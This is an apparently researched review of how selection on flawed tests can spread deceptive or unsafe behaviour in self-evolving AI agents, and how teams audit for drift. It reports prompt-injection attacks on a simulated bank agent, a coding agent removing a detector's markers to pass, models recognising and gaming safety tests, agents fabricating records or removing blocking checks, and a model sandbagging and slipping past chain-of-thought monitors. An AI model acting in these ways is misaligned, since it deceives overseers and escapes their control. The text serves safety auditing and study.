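An agent that passed by luck will probably fail if the shop repeats the test. An agent with the order-number habit will keep passing, but it treats real and simulated customers alike and doesn't need to represent the test. A deliberately deceptive agent has to recognise signs that someone is evaluating it, and behave better because of them, so that it can keep doing something the evaluator would stop. Adding order numbers to the shop's tests would expose the habit, but a deceptive agent would look for other signs of a test. An agent can also pass by interfering with the measurement, as the coding agent did when it removed the detector's markers.

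Biologists use "deception" more broadly. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of a moth that has deceptive wing markings but no idea what it is doing (in *What Does AI Want?*). The order-number habit could also count as deception in this functional sense, because it misleads the evaluator and spreads as a result. Claims that selection produces deception are much easier to support in this sense than in the deliberate one.

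### Is deception an evolutionary attractor?

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes deception as an evolutionary attractor, which would mean that populations tend to move towards it from many starting points. The paper covers agents that decide when and what to modify without a person approving each step. It also treats an agent's checks and defences as something the agent can change. A check then offers little protection, because a variant could weaken it instead of passing it honestly.

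Even then, deceptive variants would have to outcompete both openly unsafe variants and truly safe ones. The gate removes the openly unsafe variants, but truly safe variants pass it too, so deceptive variants need some other advantage over them. In the shop, that advantage is the extra stars that refunds bring. If safe behaviour earned equally good ratings, the deceptive variant would have no advantage, and any effort it spent on recognising tests would leave it worse off.

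Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-evolution. They report that all 40 malicious payloads persisted, although they also say its security scanner blocked one. This is evidence that harmful material planted by an attacker can survive from one version to the next, but it doesn't show that deception is an attractor. Showing that would require starting with honest agents and finding that deceptive ones repeatedly took over. The bidders that Ying and colleagues studied did deceive more after feedback, but their deception was aimed at clients, not at passing a safety test.

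### A simulation of evolving values

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) follows simulated populations over many generations, but uses no language models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. The alignment signal, $a$, is the belief's effect on the model's test result, and the true value, $v$, is its effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if $a$ is positive and $v$ is negative. Beliefs don't change when the model is tested, so "deceptive" here means that the test overrates them.

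A model's fitness, $F$, is the average signal of the beliefs that the test activates. Model $i$ becomes a parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the selection pressure. In the simplest version, signals and values follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

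Before selection, the share of beliefs that are harmful but have positive signals is 25% when the signal is unrelated to the value, about 10% at a correlation of 0.8, and zero at a perfect correlation. With no correlation, the share after selection averaged 34.7% over 50 runs. A rise is expected because selection favours positive signals, and half of the beliefs with positive signals are harmful in this case. Stronger selection made populations settle faster but hardly changed where they ended up. There was no mutation, so selection could only choose among the combinations present at the start.

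Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average signal but opposite average values, and the neutral cluster had a low signal. When a tenth of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% counted as deceptive at the end, which Eicher calls troubling. But the 31.8% includes any belief with a positive signal and negative value, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster fit that description before selection began. Selection may therefore not explain all of the apparent rise.

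Mutation made a larger difference to test results. Under the strongest selection pressure in that comparison, it raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96, while true value stayed slightly below zero. Eicher reports that true value with mutation fell from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest. If these runs varied as much as the earlier ones with three equal clusters, this drop is about one standard error, so chance could explain it.

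The last simulations changed the test as the population evolved. Questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when used alone. An evaluator whose signals tracked true value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher attributes this result to synergy but didn't test the changes in pairs, so a better evaluator and mutation might have done as well with a fixed test.

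The simulation shows that selection on a flawed test can spread harmful traits that score highly on that test. It assumes that such traits exist, and in the three-cluster version they score as highly as good ones. It does not estimate how often a rewriting model would produce them.

### Who controls the copying?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He reasoned that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differential copying, and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI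 that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems would count as selfish, even if it had no wish for power. People may favour selfish traits even when they make every decision to copy a system, because they fear losing to competitors.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Dog breeders also apply selection, and they have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Boudry and Friederich regard current AI as domesticated in this sense, since developers decide which systems to build on and release. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous in their view, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. They warn about AI that goes feral, copying itself and competing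 for resources without human supervision.

They also consider an AI agent that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They object that this explanation may be circular, because an agent needs selfish aims before it has a reason to hide them. For the explanation to be truly Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

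The objection works against the claim that selection creates selfishness through deliberate deception. It is weaker against inherited blind spots, which don't require the agent to have any aims. An agent could also have an unselfish reason to deceive, such as an explicit instruction to raise ratings. A gate with a blind spot can let unsafe behaviour build up over many generations, but that behaviour may be only a habit of giving improper refunds.

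*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them, but it places less trust in breeding. According to a summary of the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders selected traits that didn't affect their control over the animals, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode control. The summary also warns that any imperfect control over reproduction will select for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The gate calculation supports this if the means of escape is heritable, but random misses don't select for escape.

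*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry) answers the point about cognitive ability by arguing that chess programs have become vastly stronger without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because skill at chess doesn't help a program get past a safety test, whereas skill at writing code might. Evidence from optimised harnesses is mixed on whether controllability tends to fall as ability rises. Selection for coding performance removed most of one workflow's refusals, but other harnesses improved in both function and security.

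Müller and colleagues also point out that when anyone can copy and modify an agent, many users and platforms do the selecting. Boudry replies that this is still selective breeding, even if some of the breeders want harmful traits. For deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, in his view, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be both heritable and useful in the setting where selection takes place. He thinks current AI developers instead train against deceptive behaviour.

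Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if an agent fails once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves. They say this copying did not result from evolution but could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Because the possible harm is so great, they want precautions before the evidence is conclusive. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, for example by depriving people of a technology's benefits, but he supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

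He accepts that testers may see only behaviour, and notes that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. His main objection is that a deployed language model has no stake in being copied, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of the model, but when an optimiser has a safety gate, the number of copies a prompt leaves depends directly on whether it passes the gate. An agent could therefore come to mislead its breeder, in the moth's sense, while people still control every copy.

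Each position implies different evidence.

| Position | Who controls copying | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | Companies, militaries and users under competitive pressure | Less controllable systems displace more controllable ones of equal ability |
| Boudry and Friederich | Developers acting as breeders | Selfish and deceptive behaviour stays rare over many versions, including on tests that played no part in selection |
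| Müller and colleagues | Developers now, but perhaps nobody later | Control weakens as selection raises ability, or agents start to copy themselves with heritable differences outside human control |

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both a model's capabilities and the capacity of the whole system around it to evolve.

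For optimised harnesses, a much smaller experiment could test whether a gate selects for the appearance of safety. Researchers would run several lineages with a score and a gate, several with the score alone, and several neutral controls. They would also keep a second safety test, built by different people with different cases, and never use it to choose survivors. Suppose the share of variants that passed the gate rose from 80% to 99% in the gated lineages, while the share that passed the second test fell from 80% to 70%. If no such gap appeared in the other lineages, selection by the gate would be the likely cause. The researchers would then have to find out whether the surviving agents had a narrow habit that happened to pass the gate or recognised that they were being tested.

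## How can tests of behaviour reveal drift?

A team can tell that an agent has drifted only if it knows how the agent behaved before optimisation began. After thirty rounds of rewriting, it may be too late to find out, because the provider may have updated the model and anyone writing test cases will already have seen what the new version does. Most of the work in an audit therefore comes before the first round.

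### Preparing the audit

The shop would first save a baseline consisting of the original instructions, tools, memory and code, and the exact version of the model. It would run this baseline several times to learn how much the agent's behaviour varies when nothing has changed.

Next, people who don't work on the optimiser would write test cases about things the star rating doesn't measure, such as forbidden refunds and customers' private data. They would keep these cases hidden from both the team and the rewriting model until the evolved version is final. If the team uses the results to choose between versions, the tests become another gate, and so part of fitness, and the team needs new tests.

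The shop would then run the whole optimisation several times from the same starting point, because a single lineage can drift by chance. It would add neutral controls, like those in the arithmetic market, and a placebo, which is harmless text put where the evolved text would go. The placebo shows whether any extra text there has the same effect.

Old and new versions should face the same cases, so that the team can compare them case by case. Chen and colleagues propose a measure for this, called boundary drift:

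$$BD_t = d\big(\mathbf b(A_0),\ \mathbf b(A_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf b(A_t)$ lists the decisions of version $t$ on a fixed set of safety cases, and $d$ is a distance measure the team picks in advance, such as the share of decisions that differ. Suppose the original agent grants 10 forbidden refunds in 200 cases, and the evolved agent also grants 10, but in 10 different cases. The rate is 5% for both, yet 20 decisions have changed, so boundary drift is 10%. The measure doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, so someone still has to look at the changed cases.

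Testing at rounds 10 and 20 as well as round 30 helps the team tell when a change occurred. The team should also record which evaluator produced each score, because a change in the standard can raise a score.

### A bank agent that learns from practice

Li and Zhu (2026) followed most of these steps in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, using a simulated online bank from AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads while it works, such as a transaction record.

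Before running any model, Li and Zhu checked the benchmark's success tests by giving them deliberately wrong outcomes. Four of the 16 tests failed this check. One accepted any result, and another accepted a payment of the right amount to the wrong person. They repaired three and dropped the fourth, which left 15 families of tasks.

Each task had six variants. Two were for practice, one was for a validation step, and three stayed sealed. If anything requested a sealed variant before all the evolved agents were final, the program stopped with an error. Four of the 15 families were not used for practice.

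In each of three lineages, the original agent made 22 practice attempts with no attacks. Three learning methods then used the same record of these attempts. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and uses the new version only if it passes validation, which is a selection step. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into written procedures, and ReasoningBank stores notes on successes and failures. The frozen model Qwen 3.7 Flash ran all the agents and wrote all the learned text.

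Li and Zhu then tested each method on 135 ordinary cases and 405 with attacks. To find unauthorised changes, they compared the accounts after the agent had finished with how they should have looked after the correct actions.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Met hostile text | Attack succeeded, once met | Attack success rate | Unauthorised account changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.741 | 0.820 | 0.605 | 0.496 | 0.583 |
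| SkillOpt | 0.837 | 0.943 | 0.562 | 0.530 | 0.685 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.859 | 0.802 | 0.591 | 0.474 | 0.595 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, first run | 0.319 | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.195 | 0.217 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, corrected | 0.756 | 0.909 | 0.633 | 0.575 | 0.714 |

With SkillOpt, the agent completed more of its tasks and also made more unauthorised changes. Nothing in its practice was hostile. To see where the extra harm came from, let $E$ mean that the agent met the hostile text and $S$ that the attack succeeded. Then

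$$P(S) = P(E)\,P(S \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(S \mid \text{not } E)$$

No attack succeeded in the 579 runs in which the agent never met the text, so the last term is zero. That leaves

$$\text{original: } 0.820 \times 0.605 = 0.496 \qquad \text{SkillOpt: } 0.943 \times 0.562 = 0.530$$

The SkillOpt agent encountered more hostile text but followed it less often. Taken separately, the increased exposure raised the attack success rate by about 7 points, and the lower compliance reduced it by about 4.

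The lower obedience may not mean that the agent became more resistant. It met hostile text in about 45 more runs than the original agent did, and attacks succeeded in 11 more runs. It may have been as easy to fool as before in the old situations but harder to fool in the new ones.

Contact with planted text may have risen because of SkillOpt's instructions to look at past transactions and files before acting. The share of attacked runs in which the agent read something rose from 86.7% to 97.0%. Extra reading helps with ordinary banking tasks but also exposes the agent to planted text, so contact looks like a correlated trait. Li and Zhu didn't test this by removing individual instructions. The change is behavioural drift and isn't evidence of a new goal.

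The attack success rate also leaves out some of the harm. In 62 of SkillOpt's runs, the agent altered accounts without permission even though the attacker failed to achieve their aim, compared with 35 of the original agent's runs.

### Would another run give the same result?

These are SkillOpt's changes from the original agent, in percentage points, for each lineage.

| Measure | Changes in the three lineages |
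|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +11.1, +15.6, +2.2 |
| Met hostile text | +4.4, +19.3, +13.3 |
| Unauthorised account changes | +0.7, +12.2, +17.8 |
| Attack success rate | −7.4, +7.3, +10.4 |

A team that had run only one lineage could have concluded that optimisation made the agent safer against attacks. Three lineages are still few, because if a measure were equally likely to rise or fall, it would move in the same direction in all three a quarter of the time. Li and Zhu do not claim statistical significance.

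Comparing results on the same cases before and after optimisation shows individual gains and losses that averages hide. SkillOpt fixed 23 tasks that the original agent got wrong and broke 10 that it got right. However, about five apparent gains and five apparent losses could come from rerunning alone, because when the original agent repeated the same cases in different lineages, its results disagreed in 10 of 135 comparisons.

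The improvement was also concentrated in a few families. On the 12 families whose success tests needed no repair, task completion rose by only 2.8 points, from 0.843 to 0.870.

Ten of the net 13 gains came from the three repaired families. Unauthorised changes still rose on the other 12, from 0.596 to 0.671.

ReasoningBank is the most useful contrast because it raised task completion more than SkillOpt did, yet the agent met slightly less hostile text than before. The attack success rate also fell a little in all three lineages. An agent can therefore perform better without being exposed to more hostile text. The number of runs with unauthorised changes hardly differed, at 241 against 236.

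ReasoningBank looks less safe when compared with a placebo. Li and Zhu replaced each method's learned text with generic text and tested it on three of the nine attack goals. Attacks succeeded in 47.4% of runs with ReasoningBank's real notes and 41.5% with its placebo. For SkillOpt the figures were 50.7% and 47.0%. Both methods completed more tasks with the real text than with the placebo, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. But SkillOpt's placebos were about twice as long as the real text and ReasoningBank's about two-thirds as long, which could have affected the results in either direction.

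The audit had no neutral control, so it can't separate the effect of SkillOpt's validation step from the effect of its rewriting. A control that accepted or rejected the same edits at random would separate the two.

### An agent that was safe because it did nothing

Agent Workflow Memory at first seemed to cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 19.5%. But it had learned its procedures in another benchmark's format, in which agents write actions as text between tags. The bank's agent had to call its tools directly, so actions written as text had no effect. In 380 of 540 runs, the agent wrote out such an action and called no tools.

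Li and Zhu removed the tags and changed nothing else. Task completion rose from 0.319 to 0.756, and the attack success rate rose to 57.5%, the highest in the audit. The attack success rate had been low before because the agent couldn't act for either its customer or an attacker.

A careful reader would have noticed the problem in the other columns of the table. The agent completed few tasks and rarely met hostile text, but when it did, attacks succeeded more often than with any other method. A safety test therefore needs ordinary tasks alongside the dangerous ones.

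The test had the opposite problem with a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. That model's original agent already encountered the hostile text in all 135 attacked runs, so the test could not show an increase.

Li and Zhu's numbers come from one main model, one simulated bank and 15 families of tasks. Each method also learned only once, so the audit can't show whether the changes would grow, level off or reverse over thirty rounds.

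### How many cases does a test need?

The changes in the bank were large and started from high rates. A shop is more likely to worry about rare failures, which take many more cases to detect. To tell a failure rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent cases. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

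| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |

Even if an agent passes 300 test chats in a row, it may still fail in 1% of chats, because an agent with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the new version fails wherever the old one did and in some further cases, about 390 shared cases are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% rate. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, using the same cases gives almost no reduction.

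Cases that resemble one another count for less. Suppose a test has $n$ runs in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$. For estimating a failure rate, the runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The bank's 405 attacked runs came in 15 families of 27. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 46. Li and Zhu accordingly treat the 15 families as their independent units. The shop would likewise learn more from 50 different situations than from 500 rewordings of one complaint.

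Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per test cuts that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of cases needed to distinguish a 1% rate of the tested behaviour from a 3% rate from about 770 to 1,300. Treating the interim tests as warnings, and confirming any alarm on a fresh batch of cases, requires fewer cases overall.

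### Finding the change that caused it

Suppose the sealed tests show that version 30 gives refunds that customers didn't ask for and the original didn't. To find the cause, the shop needs a record of every version's parent, the exact edit that produced it, the model that proposed the edit, and the scores that got it accepted. Chen and colleagues would also keep the rejected candidates, because they show what the optimiser could have chosen instead.

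With such a record, the shop can use binary search to find the edit that caused the change. It tests version 15, then version 7 or 22 depending on the result, and finds the edit in about five tests. If refunds jumped from 5% to 30% of chats, each test needs about 30 chats per version. This works when a single edit introduced the behaviour and it persisted in later versions, but not when every round added a little leniency.

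The shop can then delete that edit from version 30. If the refunds continue, later rewrites have probably restated the advice in other words, or the agent's memory now contains examples of it.

Rollback is difficult when later entries and decisions depend on a faulty one. For example, an agent may have used a note saying that a customer qualifies for refunds to write a summary, used the summary to write a rule, and applied the rule in a hundred decisions. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that records such links, and uses a similar refund case as its example. When someone withdraws a faulty belief, the system also withdraws beliefs that depend on it, and sets aside summaries until it can rebuild them from sound sources. It reverses actions where it can and lists the rest as permanent, but it can't trace the effects of a faulty belief through links that nobody recorded.

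*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) adds a check that lets the system keep a conclusion if independent, trustworthy evidence supports it. The system then reruns only the affected steps. It can't undo outside effects such as payments.

Few working agents seem to have anything comparable. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability and says that the vast majority of the systems it covers cannot return to a known good state after acting irreversibly on a bad record. Even withdrawing a single record can fail. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems, none of which enforced withdrawal in every case. Two could return both the withdrawn record and its replacement, with the withdrawn one ranked first.

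### Does a repair last?

Chen and colleagues found little evidence on what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair. They compared 12 groups of existing evaluations and models of defence. None directly tested rollback, though two tested it in part. Most ended at a harmful action or a successful block.

The results so far give reasons for caution. In one experiment described by Chen and colleagues, 80% of attacks that worked through a learned skill still worked after the records behind that skill were deleted. SafeEvolve, a system that rewrites unsafe skills and retires those that lead to harm, cut the attack success rate in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but success on useful tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%.

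With selection there is a further reason to expect relapse. Deleting the advice about refunds doesn't change the ratings that favoured it. If each round has a 3% chance of producing similar advice, the chance that it returns within thirty rounds is

$$1 - 0.97^{30} \approx 60\%$$

and the ratings will again help it to spread. A lasting repair would have to change the score or the gate as well as the text.

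Chen and colleagues propose testing directly for relapse. After the repair, the team lets the agent keep adapting for a set number of updates, then repeats the same safety cases. It reports how long it watched the agent and which data stores it couldn't inspect. The team should also separate relapses it can trace to the old material from similar failures of unknown origin. In the shop, a traceable relapse would mean that the clean-up missed something, while a failure of unknown origin might mean that selection had found the same habit again.

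### Auditors that write their own tests

Sealed cases cover only the problems their writers thought of, but automated auditors can search more widely. The best-known is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A person gives it a short instruction describing a situation to explore. One model, the auditor, then talks to the target model, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target calls. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation for problems such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) came with 181 ready-made instructions.

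According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's auditing agents caught models in such searches using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

An ordinary Petri audit of an evolved agent would leave out the harness, which is the part that has changed. The auditor normally makes up the system prompt and tools, so it tests only the underlying model. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) built an add-on called DISH that runs the target inside a real harness while the auditor controls what comes in. They used it with standard coding harnesses. The shop could use the same approach to run identical audits on its original and evolved harnesses.

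A test for drift would have to keep the auditor's set-up identical each time, because small differences can change the results a lot. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor different background material and measured the effect on reward hacking in coding tasks, scored from 1 to 10. With one pair of auditor and target, records from a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1, and the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this increase. With another pair, a sample codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

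The target models stayed the same throughout, so these swings do not reflect changes in their tendencies. A Petri score is best used as a comparison under fixed conditions, not as a failure rate. The three judges also agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### When the agent recognises the test

Invented test situations often look less realistic than real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed target models pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the models would choose the audit half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

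The researchers then had the auditor draft several versions of each move and the target model criticise them and pick the most realistic. This raised the figures to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%. It also changed what the audits uncovered. Sonnet 4.6 refused when an audit announced the harm, but went along when the harm was part of routine work. However, audits that used the same budget to run longer drew out more bad behaviour, so there is a trade-off between realism and thoroughness. Realism can also make opportunities to misbehave harder to notice. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but some models then missed the subtler opportunities.

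Newer models seem to notice tests more often. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the US level within months. Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how those choices changed.

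One small experiment suggests that telling an agent it is being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

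Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Infobae describes a study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test of respecting warnings and in similar cases from real coding work. All six did worse on the test than in the real cases, by 10 to 37 points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but a team still can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

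Comparing harnesses has the advantage that the same frozen model runs both versions, so its skill at spotting tests stays the same, but an audit can still miss drift. Suppose the evolved agent grants forbidden refunds in 20% of real chats and the original in 6%, but both drop to 1% whenever a chat looks like a test. The audit would then find no drift. The evolved text may also make the agent more alert to signs of a test, or tell it to behave differently when they appear. The shop can check for this by running both versions with and without a line that announces a test. If the line changes one version's behaviour much more than the other's, the ordinary comparison isn't safe to rely on.

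Tests can also start from real conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues each audit from the transcript of a real coding session. The shop could cut real chats just before the refund decision and let both versions carry on. It should include some chats that the evolved agent didn't handle, because Menon and colleagues found that agents can adopt the drift in a record they inherit. OpenAI warns that models can still notice when the simulated tool results don't fit the real conversation.

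The shop can also compare its tests with its logs, as Hsu and Arnesen did. People would review a random sample of real chats in which the policy forbade a refund, without knowing which version of the agent had handled them. If the agent grants refunds much more often in those chats than in the tests, the shop should trust the logs and rebuild the tests.

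## What can an agent's text, reasoning and internal activity reveal?

Behavioural tests can find drift only in the situations they cover. A team can also look for drift in the text the optimiser has changed, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and the numbers the model computes internally while it reads.

### Comparing versions of the text

The simplest check is a diff, which lists the lines added and removed between two versions of a prompt, memory store or program. It works best when the purpose of a change is clear from the changed lines. For example, a diff would show that "resolve the customer's problem" had become "make sure the customer leaves five stars", or that the line limiting refunds to 100 dollars had been deleted.

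Other edits have effects that a reviewer can't predict from the wording without also knowing how the agent's tools work. Suppose the shop's instructions tell the agent to check the order number before it gives a refund, and a rewrite adds "Settle each complaint in a single reply wherever you can." A reviewer would probably approve, since customers dislike long exchanges. But many customers leave out their order number, and asking for it takes a second reply, so the agent starts giving refunds without it. If the shop's tool could find orders by email address, the same sentence would do no harm.

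Code raises the same difficulty. Agent 114 got its perfect score because it disabled a detector by removing the markers it relied on. A diff would have shown that the markers were missing, but only a reviewer who knew what they were for would have seen the problem.

Reversing a visible edit may not reverse its effects. In one run described in *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let the agent accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. A diff of the first and last descriptions would have shown no change, but the agent's behaviour was still nearly as far from its starting point as it had been just before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the edit's effect, or they may just have changed the topics the agent wrote about.

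### Why reading every memory isn't enough

An agent sees only a few of its memories at a time. If the shop's agent has 200 notes and retrieves three for each chat, there are about 1.3 million combinations, and a note that has no effect in one may change the agent's behaviour in another.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose the agent gives refunds that customers didn't ask for in 2% of chats, and each refund note in its context doubles the odds. One note raises the rate to 3.9%, and three raise it to 14%. Detecting the effect of one note would take about 1,200 chats with the note and 1,200 without it. Detecting the combined effect of three would take about 76 of each. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o became less safe as it retrieved more memories that were individually harmless.

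A memory can also affect a task that a reader would not connect with it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories about a user's private life and a professional task that required a tool. In one example, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent might therefore choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before a large merge of a product catalogue. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of critical settings moved to a worse value than the agent chose with no memories, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the cases to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates show how susceptible the models are, not how often such drift occurs in use.

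Searching the memories for suspicious words would catch only part of this. When Dabas and colleagues moved each set of memories to a different task that shared no key terms with them, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

Replaying a task without a memory's suspect content gives better evidence of whether the memory affects an agent's behaviour than reading the memory does. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, describe an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the second stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials. Their method returns the agent to its state just before an action, has a language model remove the harmful content from one memory, and runs the rest of the task with and without the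 change. It repeats each comparison because an agent can act differently on two identical runs. Testing five memories takes five extra replays at every action, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the results, for use when there is no time for replays.

The study examined misleading memories of the kind an attacker might plant. In a memory store shaped by customer ratings, several notes may recommend the same thing. If any one of three notes is enough to trigger a refund, neutralising one changes nothing, so the method would test each note in turn and miss all three. The shop would have to neutralise related notes together.

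The content of an agent's memory sometimes has little effect on how well the agent performs. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers damaged agents' memories and measured how many tasks the agents still completed. Damaging full records of past attempts clearly lowered success on most tasks. Removing ReasoningBank's short notes also lowered success, but replacing their content with irrelevant text or strings of symbols made little difference.

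This complicates the finding that harmless memories make agents less safe. In the length-matched control for that finding, the agent's prompt had no section of past experience, and having such a section may make an agent more ready to act, whatever the notes contain. Repeating the safety tests with symbols in place of the notes would show whether it does.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how far the contents of a memory store have drifted from a trusted record when the store is too large to read. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The drift score is the distance between the lists. It can show that a store has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Changing "with a receipt" to "without a receipt" may barely raise the score, while summarising fifty harmless notes may raise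 it a lot.

### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. If the shop's agent writes "a refund should get five stars" and then issues a refund, the monitor has evidence about the agent's reasons that the refund alone doesn't provide.

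Researchers have found problems by reading models' chains of thought. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad advice or writing insecure code. The model then sometimes took on another character in its chains of thought, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for bad advice did this on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice.

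Researchers were already unsure how long such evidence would last. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

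Most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes Astra's system card (its safety report), which describes a decline on the company's standard tests of monitorability. These tests measure how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's misbehaviour.

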